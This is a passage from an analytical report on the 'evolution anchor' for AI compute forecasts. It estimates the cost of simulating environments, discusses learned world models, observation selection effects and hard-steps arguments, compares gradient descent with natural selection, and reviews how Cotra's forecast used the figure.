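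A worm probably doesn't need this much. *C. elegans* has no eyes and finds food mainly by smell, taste and touch. Tracking one smell on a grid of 100 points around the worm, with ten operations per point and four updates a second, would take 4,000 FLOP/s (own example). This excludes the worm's body and the soil it moves through. The upper limit given earlier for the physics of a walking fly was 10^11 FLOP/s, the same as the figure for the modest graphics card.

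The commenter doesn't think the worms matter much and would rather give a card to each human-sized creature. Ten billion such creatures would get about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough for nearly photorealistic scenes. But the anchor consists almost entirely of worms' neurons. If worms matter too little to need a decent simulated environment, it is hard to justify counting their neurons. Without them, the total for brains would fall, and 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment might no longer be negligible by comparison.

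### Boundaries, consistency and time

Sempere doubted that the planet would divide so neatly into squares. Animals, water and smells cross from one square to the next, so neighbouring squares have to exchange information constantly. Sempere suggested that the world could instead be a series of closed rooms, each ten metres by ten. This would remove the need for that exchange, but also migration, rivers and any predator that needs a large territory.

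Using less computation on empty areas also makes it harder to keep the world consistent. Suppose an animal digs a burrow and leaves. If the program stops simulating that patch of ground, it has to use memory to store the burrow for the animal's return. Generating the patch again from a random seed, as some brain simulations do with synapses, would produce ground without a burrow.

Sempere also worried about how much of the work could run in parallel. If neighbouring squares exchange information once per simulated millisecond, and each exchange takes a microsecond, which is fast for a network, the simulation can run at most 1,000 times faster than real time. Replaying 600 million years would then take at least 600,000 years, and adding more chips would not shorten this (own arithmetic). Even with the longer steps of about 17 milliseconds that many video games use, the replay would take some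 35,000 years.

The commenter answered that time didn't matter in a thought experiment about whether that much computation would be enough. Sempere replied that the number of FLOP then can't be used to predict when anyone could do it. The delay adds nothing to the total in FLOP, but it would prevent anyone from finishing a full-length rerun on any machine built from ordinary networks. The commenter later agreed that readers who put a lot of weight on the evolution anchor should hold this calculation to a higher standard, and that it might not meet that standard.

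### One world for a worm and for a person

How much the environment adds depends on the size of the brains and on how many animals share the world. The table compares the computation for different brains with that for one world, using the whole *Minecraft* figure of 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s for the world. The worm's lower rate and the human rate are Cotra's, and the other rates are the earlier figures for integrate-and-fire neurons (own arithmetic).

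| Animal | Brain (FLOP/s) | World's cost divided by one brain's | Animals that must share the world to reduce its cost to 10% of their brains' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, Cotra's rate | 10^4 | 50 million | 500 million |
| Worm, integrate-and-fire | 10^7 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Fruit fly | 6 × 10^9 | 80 | 800 |
| Mouse | 3 × 10^12 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Human | 10^15 | 0.0005 | 1 |

The same game takes 50 million times as much computation as one worm's brain, but only 1/2,000 as much as one person's. Cotra's assumption is therefore very safe for human-sized brains but badly wrong for a world containing a single worm.

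Sharing reduces only part of the cost. If n animals live in a world, the cost of everything outside their brains, relative to the brains, is (own notation):

W / (n·b) + s / b

Here b is the rate for one brain, W is the rate for everything the animals share, such as terrain and weather, and s is the rate for what each animal needs separately, such as body physics and sensory input. The first term shrinks as more animals share the world, but the second stays the same. If a worm's brain takes 10^4 FLOP/s and its body takes 10^11 FLOP/s, simulating the worm takes ten million times as much computation as simulating its brain alone, even if it shares a planet with 10^21 others.

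More than 90% of the *Minecraft* figure is for the graphics card, which draws pictures for one human player, so it counts mostly toward s. Other animals could need less. A computer screen has about two million pixels, while the simulated fly described earlier sees 721 points with each eye. If the computation for drawing falls in proportion to the number of points, a fly's view takes about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, or 6% of its brain's rate (own arithmetic). The senses of a small-brained animal may therefore take little computation, and its body is more likely to take the larger share.

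### How fine does the world have to be?

A weather model takes little computation. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a run on Japan's Earth Simulator that used about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate one day of the global atmosphere. That is 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, almost exactly the *Minecraft* figure (own arithmetic). Their estimate for a billion years is 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which assumes that the simulation runs in real time, but it ran about 57 times faster. At either speed, simulating the atmosphere would add a negligible amount to 10^41 FLOP.

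The cost is low because the grid is coarse. That model divided the atmosphere into cells about 10 kilometres wide, and a cell that size has one temperature and one wind for every animal in it. Making the cells ten times smaller in all three dimensions requires 1,000 times as many of them, and the time steps must also be about ten times shorter. The total therefore rises 10,000-fold. The table applies this rule (own arithmetic):

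| Width of a cell | Rate (FLOP/s) | Compared with all nervous systems, at 10^25 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 5 × 10^11 | Negligible |
| 100 m | 5 × 10^19 | 0.0005% |
| 10 m | 5 × 10^23 | 5% |
| 1 m | 5 × 10^27 | 500 times as much |
| 1 cm | 5 × 10^35 | 50 billion times as much |

On Misha Yagudin's scale from the first section, the computation added by 10-metre cells is within the error of the original estimate, while 1-centimetre cells are a "disaster". The table somewhat overstates the computation needed, because most of the air is far above any animal. Using 1-metre cells only in the lowest ten metres would cut their computation several thousandfold and make it manageable again. But a worm's surroundings vary over fractions of a millimetre, and the table leaves out soil and water, where nearly all worms live.

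The most extreme option is to simulate every atom. The blogger Meandering Moose, whose estimate Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, argued that because evolution changes DNA, a true upper bound should work at the level of molecules. The calculation multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, by a million to cover other life and the environment, and by 10^16 seconds. At one FLOP per atom per second, this gives 10^60 FLOP.

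Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary and one FLOP per atom much too low. The earlier estimate for simulating a bacterium's atoms is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s per atom, which would raise the total to roughly 5 × 10^77 FLOP (own arithmetic). No foreseeable computer could reach either total. But most of those atoms would do nothing of interest. The interiors of rocks, for instance, hardly change and resemble one another, so a program could compute one and reuse the result.

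### Animals as one another's environment

Much of an animal's environment consists of other living things. When predators become faster, prey that notice them sooner are more likely to survive, and the descendants of those prey put selection pressure on the predators in turn. Because of this co-evolution, the challenges an animal faces keep changing, so nobody can specify them all before the simulation starts.

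Interactions take extra computation because the program must detect which animals meet. Checking every pair among 10^21 worms would take about 5 × 10^41 checks each time. An efficient program would compare each worm only with its neighbours. With ten neighbours, ten checks a second and ten operations per check, this would take 1,000 FLOP/s per worm, a tenth of Cotra's rate for the worm's nervous system (own arithmetic). A fight, a chase or a mating would take more, because the program would also have to calculate the contact between two moving bodies.

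The brains of predators and rivals add no extra computation, because a count of all nervous systems already includes them. Organisms without neurons are a larger problem. One reader of Sempere's post pointed out that simple organisms solve difficult problems without neurons, and that dividing the world into neurons and environment makes this problem-solving part of the environment. An estimate that treats the environment as a physics engine would leave out immune systems, for example.

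There are about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells, so the 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s allowed for the environment would give each cell one operation every two weeks. Giving each cell one operation per second would raise the anchor by a factor of 500,000 (own arithmetic), but that rate is still far too low to simulate the chemistry of a cell that grows, mutates and competes.

A simulation could avoid modelling each microbe by treating infection as a probability of falling ill that rises with crowding, which takes a few operations per animal. But that rule wouldn't evolve, whereas real parasites adapt to their hosts' defences. Some biologists think sexual reproduction spread partly because it shuffles those defences each generation. A simulation without evolving parasites might still produce intelligence, but it would lose whatever the pressure from parasites contributed.

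Shulman and Bostrom regard the contest between parasites and immune systems as largely wasted effort from an engineer's point of view. They may be right about the immune system itself, but the claim is harder to make about predators, prey and social rivals, which many biologists think directly favoured intelligence.

Co-evolution can also reduce the computation needed to simulate the environment. In Go, for instance, nearly all the difficulty comes from the opponent rather than the rules, and AlphaGo's successor learned entirely by playing against itself. A world with simple physics and clever rivals could be demanding in the same way, and most of the computation would then be used to simulate brains, as Cotra assumed.

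### Computing only what somebody notices

Nick Bostrom argued in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that an advanced civilisation simulating people like us would need to simulate only enough of their environment to keep them from noticing irregularities. The simulation could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and represent distant stars in compressed form. It could fill in microscopic details elsewhere when somebody looked through a microscope. Human senses take in perhaps 10^8 bits a second, so supplying that input would take little computation compared with simulating the brain.

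The proposal suits a world of people much better than it suits evolution. The anchor's 10^21 worms would average about two million per square metre of the planet's surface (own arithmetic), so almost all the soil would be observed. The program could still skip the stars and the deep rock, but a world for worms would hardly include those anyway.

Selection also depends on things that no animal notices. A toxin in a leaf kills the insect that eats it, even if the insect can't taste it. Ahuja and Schmidt considered limiting the simulated world's detail to what humans, or the human ancestor with the sharpest senses, could perceive. They recognized that this would leave out microorganisms, which strongly affected who survived even though nobody could see them for most of history.

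Bostrom's simulators can also correct their mistakes. They know what each person believes, so they can add details just before someone looks, and they can edit the brain of anyone who spots an error. In a simulation of evolution, an error can matter even if nobody notices it, because animals that benefit from it leave more descendants. The computer artist Karl Sims, who evolved swimming and walking creatures in a simulated world in 1994, warned that such creatures will exploit any bug that gives them free energy, even a rounding error. Editing the animals afterwards would interfere with the selection that the simulation is supposed to reproduce.

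Bostrom's method might work for the last few million years, when the animals of interest had large brains and were few, but those years make up less than 1% of the period the anchor covers.

### Worlds that a neural network generates

A learned world model is an almost literal implementation of Bostrom's idea. It is a neural network that predicts what an observer will see next from what the observer has just seen and done. It contains no hand-written physics and computes little beyond the observer's view.

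Clark, in *Import AI 384*, describes an early example of a neural network simulating an environment, Google's GameNGen of 2024. An AI system learned to play *Doom*, and a neural network then trained on the recorded play until it could generate the game itself. Unlike a recording, an environment generated this way can respond when an animal does something new. GameNGen produced 20 images a second on a single AI chip. The original *Doom* ran on 1993 home computers with less than a millionth of that chip's speed.

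Later models are more capable but have the same drawback. Dreamer 4, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, imitates *Minecraft* in real time on one data-centre GPU. The GPU's peak of 10^15 FLOP/s is about 2,000 times the computing power that Sempere allowed for the real game (own arithmetic). The model's memory covers about ten seconds, so something that leaves the screen for longer may be different when it returns.

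Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates many kinds of worlds from written descriptions and keeps them consistent for a few minutes. The company didn't publish how much computation it uses. When some subscribers gained access in January 2026, Google limited each generated world to 60 seconds, and one of the developers explained that every session occupies its own chip.

One chip per observer is reasonable for a human-sized brain, since it would only double Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. For 10^21 worms, the chips would add up to 10^36 FLOP/s, or 100 billion times the computation needed for their nervous systems (own arithmetic). A smaller network would be enough for a worm, which has no use for detailed images, but nobody has published an estimate of how much computation one would need.

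These models also generate a separate view for each observer, while evolution needs many animals to affect one another in the same place. Google DeepMind listed interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem when it introduced Genie 3. A more serious problem is that a learned model predicts well only in situations that resemble its training data, and no recordings exist of animals that have yet to evolve. Learned models could still replace parts of an ordinary simulation that take a lot of computation, such as calculating the airflow around a wing.

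### Worlds made for the purpose

At the opposite extreme from simulating every atom, the world could be as abstract as a set of puzzles. Shulman and Bostrom favour this kind of artificial world and note that evolution had a physically realistic one "for free", while a programmer has to use computation for every bit of realism.

One of their arguments is that natural environments often select only weakly for intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, which can outweigh the benefits of cleverer behaviour. In very dangerous surroundings, most animals die before they can benefit from learning. An engineer could make the simulated world less deadly and set tests that gradually get harder, so that each small improvement in reasoning brought a reward.

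Such a world could also reduce the computation needed for brains. Natural selection tests an animal over its whole life, but Shulman and Bostrom expect a well-designed test to need far fewer operations than simulating a lifetime of neural activity. For example, a one-hour test of a worm that lives for three weeks would cut the computation about 500-fold (own arithmetic).

Cotra points out that luck has a large effect on which animals survive in nature, whereas an artificial test can measure exactly the behaviour the designer wants. If an improvement raises an animal's chance of survival from 50% to 51%, it takes roughly 10,000 lives for the difference to stand out from chance (own arithmetic). She also thinks natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Both points are reasons to lower the anchor, but she chose not to, partly to make up for things it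 leaves out, such as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals with few neurons.

*JaxLife* (2024), a simulator for evolving artificial agents, has a simple environment that still changes in interesting ways. Its land is a grid of cells, each with an amount of energy, a rate of gaining more, and an amount that each action there uses. At every step the program slightly shifts the pattern from which it generates the terrain, and each cell moves back towards that pattern, which produces something like climate change or continental drift. A world with a million such cells, at ten operations per cell and ten steps a second, would take 10^8 FLOP/s, less than a fiftieth of the figure for a fly's brain (own example).

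Nobody has evolved anything close to human intelligence in a world like this, so Shulman and Bostrom's case is still an argument about plausibility. The success of AI models that learn mainly from text supports it only indirectly. Reading the text takes almost no computation, but the people who wrote it had evolved and lived in a rich world.

The designer of a simulated environment also has to know how the real one behaves. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* discusses what people could build with the algorithms of 2020 and a trillion times more computation, and one of its scenarios is to evolve AI in a virtual world. A commenter with experience in aerospace objected that computation often isn't what limits physical simulations. For example, engineers can't reliably predict how fuel sloshes in zero gravity because they lack good experimental data. Creatures that evolved in a standard physics engine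 might therefore be poorly suited to the real world. This matters much more if they have to control bodies than if they only have to prove theorems.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider avoiding the simulated world by giving the creatures robot bodies. The physics would then need no computation, but evolution would run in real time. They estimate that repeating important steps in evolution might take millions of years, and the robots would have to survive and reproduce in the wild.

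### The least detailed world that would work

The useful figure would be the computation needed to simulate the simplest world in which selection could still produce intelligence, as Sempere suggested. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate it in 2023 but gave up.

They spent about five hours trying to estimate the computation needed by scaling up from existing simulations. Rerunning evolution would involve many more interactions than any current simulation includes, and they couldn't tell how fast the computation would grow with the number of interactions. They then spent about 15 hours on how detailed the simulated world would need to be and made little progress. Twenty hours isn't much for a question like this, so their failure doesn't show that nobody could do better.

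They also had a reason to stop besides lack of time. A proper answer would probably describe a smaller world with fewer animals. The anchor has some credibility because it is based on something that happened, the evolution of intelligence on a planet with roughly this many animals. An estimate for a smaller, simpler world would depend instead on a guess about what evolution could have done without.

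## Does evolution's computation set an upper limit on what building intelligence requires?

An upper limit here means an amount of computation that would be enough, even if far less would also work. Evolution seems to provide one. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, and Cotra estimates that animals' nervous systems did the equivalent of about 10^41 FLOP in that time. Engineers with that much computation, plus a simulated world, would apparently need no method cleverer than selection to produce intelligence too.

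The roboticist Hans Moravec began making a similar argument in 1976. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he compares intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

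The AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose initials are on the file, apparently wrote *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which objects that a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas of the day. It adds that the computers of the time might reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. In that case, the amount of computation done by the brain or by evolution would reveal little about how much engineers need.

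### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that share their first two premises. The first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence. The second is that it did so without extraordinary luck, so most planets with life would end up with something similar.

The argument from problem difficulty adds the premise that a problem evolution can solve without such luck is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will probably solve it before long. Engineers may use any method, so this argument doesn't depend on the estimates in the last two sections. The argument from evolutionary algorithms does, because its added premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant selection.

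Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first version needs separate evidence that engineers are good at solving such problems. Someone who is optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the argument from evolution. Engineers' record compared with evolution's is mixed, since they have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which evolution never did, but nobody has built a bacterium from raw chemicals.

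The second version fails if the computer has to repeat all of evolution's computation. A gigawatt data centre would need trillions of years to reach 10^41 FLOP, even if simulating the environment took no computation. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this version depends on how much computation a more efficient search could save, and that the search might have to reduce the total by as many as thirty orders of magnitude.

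### What an engineer could leave out

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is often something other than intelligence. An engineer building intelligence could skip selection for metabolism and disease resistance, and wouldn't have to keep testing mutations that have always been lethal.

Selection also doesn't generalise from failures. If three mutations that damage the same protein have all proved harmful, an engineer would expect a fourth to be harmful too, but selection can remove it only after it has occurred in an organism.

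Evolution can also get stuck in a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. In the human retina, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensing cells and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's fibres run behind the cells, so it has no blind spot. No series of small improvements has reversed our arrangement, but an engineer could redesign it or set a graded series of tests that led evolution past the local optimum.

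The table shows Cotra's estimate and the top of the 2012 range reduced by 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude, which are Shulman and Bostrom's guesses at the possible saving in computation. The reduced figures are this report's own calculations.

| Orders of magnitude saved | Left of 10^41 FLOP | Left of 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | 3 × 10^46 |
| 10 | 10^31 | 3 × 10^41 |
| 25 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^26 |

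A saving of 25 orders of magnitude can't apply to Cotra's figure, because it would leave only enough computation to run one human-sized brain for ten seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s, too short to test whether it can learn. The same saving applied to the top of the 2012 range would leave less computation than the largest AI training runs of 2026 probably use. The uncertainty about how wasteful evolution was is therefore as large as the uncertainty about neuron models, and the two multiply.

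### How much one trial can teach

The evolution anchor assumes that engineers' methods will be, in Cotra's words, "about as efficient as natural selection". Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, gets far more information from each trial than natural selection does. A network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights. After each trial, the program calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

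Suppose a program with two weights predicts a number as w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ (own example). Both weights start at 0, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the right answer is 5. The program predicts 0, so the squared error is 25.

- **Gradient descent** calculates that the error falls at a rate of 10 per unit of w₁ and 20 per unit of w₂. If it changes each weight by a tenth of its rate, the weights become 1 and 2, and the prediction becomes 5. With this step size, one trial is enough.
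- **Selection** makes copies with random changes. One copy has weights of 0.5 and −0.3, which give an error of about 26. Another has −0.2 and 0.6, which give an error of 16. Selection keeps the second copy, although its first weight has moved in the wrong direction, and discards the first copy along with its useful change to w₁.

Selection depends only on which copy did better, whereas the gradient gives the effect of each weight. The gradient's advantage grows with the size of the network. Measuring the effects of a billion weights separately would take a billion runs of the network. Calculating the whole gradient takes about as much computation as three runs, or some 300 million times less (own arithmetic).

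This comparison exaggerates gradient descent's advantage over real evolution. Sexual reproduction puts mutations in new combinations, which lets selection sort many of them at once. Gradient descent also works only when the error changes smoothly with the weights, and an animal's survival does not change smoothly. People still choose a network's overall design largely by trial and error.

Cotra's forecast includes an estimate, called the "genome anchor", for a search that resembles evolution but uses gradients. It assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, according to a 2022 guide to the forecast by the research group Epoch AI. The median estimate is 10^33 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

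### Was Earth lucky?

The requirement could also be far higher than 10^41 FLOP. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, the intelligent beings on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers only find themselves in worlds that produced observers. If intelligence was that unlikely to evolve on Earth, a single rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail to produce it, and producing it reliably would require simulating a huge number of planets.

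In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could easily have evolved on a planet where no animal had sonar, so its presence in bats and dolphins is evidence that sonar isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. Our own intelligence isn't the same kind of evidence, because any observer who considers the question must already be intelligent.

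How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and don't know how the coin landed.

Under the **self-sampling assumption**, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of your kind who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that your number is 10 or lower, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has such a number after heads and only 1% of people do after tails.

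Under the **self-indication assumption**, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. On waking, you should therefore think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, since it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that your room number is low then brings the odds back to even.

Under self-sampling, the mere existence of humans doesn't show whether intelligence evolves easily, because all evolved intelligent beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rare it is. Under self-indication, we should be almost certain that we live in a universe where intelligence evolves easily, because such a universe contains more observers like us, by a factor of up to 10^1000 in this example.

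Almost no biological evidence could overturn that certainty. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if the other evidence favoured the opposite by a trillion trillion to one. The assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as there was any chance of this to begin with. Many people would see these results as reasons to doubt the assumption.

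Even the self-indication assumption doesn't guarantee that rerunning evolution would produce intelligence. If intelligence evolved too easily, it would usually appear earlier in a planet's life, and aliens might have settled Earth before us. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Simulations of Earth might then fail thousands of times for each success.

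### Evidence from octopuses and crows

Someone who prefers self-sampling can look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort, such as clever animals on other branches of the family tree. Observers must find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they could exist even if it had never evolved on another branch.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem to perform roughly as well as great apes in some tests.

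If memory and tool use were astronomically hard to evolve from a primitive nervous system, they wouldn't have appeared several times on one planet. This is good evidence against bad odds in the middle of the story. It is weaker for the beginning and the end:

- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Something about those neurons may have been a rare stroke of luck that made large brains possible. Eyes are a warning, because they look like independent inventions but all use related light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor.
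- No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. The last step may be very hard, or the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and all the other hominids are gone.

Octopus intelligence may also be unable to develop further. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else.

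### What the timing can rule out

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on a planet that will stay habitable for five or six billion. If intelligence typically took far less time, we should expect to have appeared earlier. If it typically took far more, it would evolve on only a few planets, and on those it would have to appear while the planet was still habitable, as it did on Earth. A close match between the typical time and how long a planet stays habitable would be a coincidence, so Carter thought intelligence was probably rare.

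The timing also limits how many rare events there could have been. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. When several hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing all n of them within a time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed, the share that finish within a fraction f of the habitable period is therefore f^n. Earth was about 80% of the way through when humans appeared (own arithmetic):

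| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

More detailed simulations by the economist Robin Hanson also gave 21% for seven steps. More than about seven hard steps is unlikely, and hundreds are practically ruled out. The calculation assumes that steps are permanent and that the planet would have stayed habitable for another billion years. An earlier catastrophe would have shortened the time left and allowed more steps.

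However, this limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. Hanson compares the situation to a burglar who has an hour to pick several locks, where we hear only about successful burglaries. In those, a lock that normally takes 10 hours and one that normally takes a million years would both have taken about 15 or 20 minutes. A single step could therefore still have been a one-in-a-trillion accident.

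The method gives more information about recent history. If the arrival of humans was the last of seven hard steps, the chance that any of the other six fell within the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees' is about 0.8% (own arithmetic). Shulman infers that a program as capable as a chimpanzee might be followed fairly soon by one as capable as a person.

Luck early in evolution also matters less to engineers than luck later on. Cotra counts computation only from the first neurons, and a programmer who starts with working model neurons doesn't need to repeat the origin of life. Luck in the evolution of the neuron would matter only if the models left out whatever made real neurons special.

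### The price of bad luck

Ahuja and Schmidt list an allowance for selection effects of up to six orders of magnitude, which they attribute to Ege Erdil. It would raise the anchor from 10^41 to as much as 10^47 FLOP. The size of the allowance is a judgement about how lucky Earth might have been, because nobody can measure that luck.

However, making up for a one-in-a-million chance can take far less than a million times the computation. If evolving intelligence requires seven hard steps, running one simulated world about seven times as long multiplies its chance of success by roughly a million, because 7^7 is about 800,000 (own arithmetic). The simulation can run that long because its sun need not die. With only one hard step, the same increase in chance requires running the world about a million times as long.

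A programmer can also save partial successes. Suppose two steps each succeed in one run out of 1,000. Restarting from the beginning after every failure would take about a million runs. If the programmer saved the first world that got past step one and ran copies of it, it would take only about 2,000 shorter runs (own example). But the programmer would have to recognise the first step when it happened, which might be very hard if its benefits appeared only hundreds of millions of simulated years later.

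### How forecasters used the figure

The evolution anchor reached its widest audience as one of the six anchors in Cotra's 2020 forecast. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights, which assume the training methods of that year:

| Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
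| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of these are far too low | – | 10% |

"Feedback" here means how long a model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra's best guess for the computation required was therefore well below evolution's total of 10^41 FLOP. But she left some probability that the requirement was higher, so she didn't treat evolution's total as a firm limit.

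Others relied on it mainly as a loose limit. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy when it commissioned the forecast, thought AI would almost certainly not be built by brute-force trial and error. But in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky noted that by 2100 companies were projected to be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed. This was one reason Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by then at about two in three. That reason would be weaker if accounting for the missing environment or Earth's luck added many orders of magnitude to the estimate.

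Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole method of estimating AI's computing needs from biology. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because computers use energy very differently from brains. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation differently too. On this view, the amount of computation engineers need depends on how much they know about building minds, and we can't learn from biology how that amount falls as their knowledge grows.

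He added that an estimate based on evolution is bound to be too high. Repeating evolution is what someone would do with no idea how to design a mind, and people rarely lose knowledge once they have it. In 2006, someone could have predicted that some method would beat selection without foreseeing the success of gradient descent.

This objection is strong against treating 10^41 FLOP as a best guess but weaker against treating it as an upper limit, since an upper limit can be far too high and still be valid. But a limit that is too high by an unknown amount doesn't help much in predicting a date. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

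The evolution anchor had little effect on Cotra's forecast date. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and removing them barely changes the result. The forecast's median of about 2050 was too late mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. A later version of the model with corrected growth rates gives 2030.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her forecast to earlier dates, partly because training with quick feedback looked more promising. She gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Newer forecasts can use direct measurements of AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programming, and also uses companies' revenue and the length of the tasks AI can complete.

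### What the AI systems of 2026 add

The earlier extrapolation puts the largest training runs of late 2026 at about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about 30 trillion times less than the evolution anchor and below the lowest of Cotra's medians (own arithmetic). Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day.

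These AI systems acquired whatever abilities they have with far less than 10^41 FLOP. General human-level AI could in principle still need that much, but then the remaining abilities would take trillions of times more computation than everything AI has learned so far. Recent progress makes this hard to believe.

The best reply is that these systems learned from text that people wrote, which already contains arithmetic, physics, arguments and plans. A model that learns to multiply from a textbook doesn't have to invent multiplication or evolve the brain that invented it.

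Part of this inheritance comes from culture, which changes much faster than genes. Moravec's essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* distinguished slow natural evolution from faster cultural and technological evolution. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had used a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for thirty years, all human thought would come to about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the evolution anchor (own arithmetic). Including the evolution of those people's brains brings the total back to 10^41 FLOP or more.

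Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's computation, because human writing already exists, just as finished brains exist for anyone who wants to scan one. In this respect, training a language model is closer to copying than to a fresh search, although the model copies what people wrote and not how their brains work. For someone who wants to build an intelligent system on Earth in 2026, the relevant quantity is the additional computation for training.

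The reply matters more for the separate question of how much computation it would take to produce intelligence without help from intelligent beings. Language models are poor evidence on that question. They train on trillions of words, while a person hears perhaps a few hundred million by adulthood. Evolution apparently gave people something that lets them learn from far fewer words, and the models make up for lacking it by training on more text.

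A contributor to the discussion of *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argues that training should be compared with what one person learns in a lifetime rather than with evolution. A lifetime of about a billion seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s is 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4's training used about twenty times as much (this report's calculation), yet GPT-4 still fell short of a person in many ways. The comparison therefore leaves out some of what a newborn's brain already has, unless GPT-4's training was an inefficient way to learn.

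Systems that learn without human examples are better evidence, though their skills are narrower. AlphaGo's successor surpassed every human Go player by playing against itself, using far less computation than evolution did. Even so, its designers supplied the rules, a way to score each game and a learning method that people had invented.

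## Can complex systems arise from computation without deliberate design?

AlphaGo's successor found strategies that its designers didn't know, but it did so under conditions that they had chosen. Whether that counts as complexity without design depends on what the designers are supposed to have left out. People who discuss the question often run together three claims:

- Nobody has to design the result. Complex things can appear in a computer even though no one specified them.
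- Nobody has to design the conditions. Complex things would appear even if no one had chosen the instruction set, the rewards or the simulated physics for that purpose.
- More computation is enough. Running the same system for longer, or on a larger scale, keeps producing more complexity.

Experiments have supported the claim about results since 1991. The other two claims matter more for rerunning evolution, because both would have to be true for someone to do it with only a very large computer.

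### Parasites in a computer's memory

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that runs self-copying programs. Its memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each run starts with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, which measures itself, reserves a free block of memory and copies itself there. The system flips bits at random, so some copies contain mutations. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors. Tierra doesn't score the programs on any task.

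Tierra's programs find pieces of code by searching for short patterns of marker instructions. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. One flipped bit can turn the first marker into 1110. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring has no copying routine. Programs in Tierra can run each other's code but can't overwrite it. When the offspring searches for 1100, the search continues into neighbouring memory. If it reaches a complete program, the offspring uses that program's routine to copy itself.

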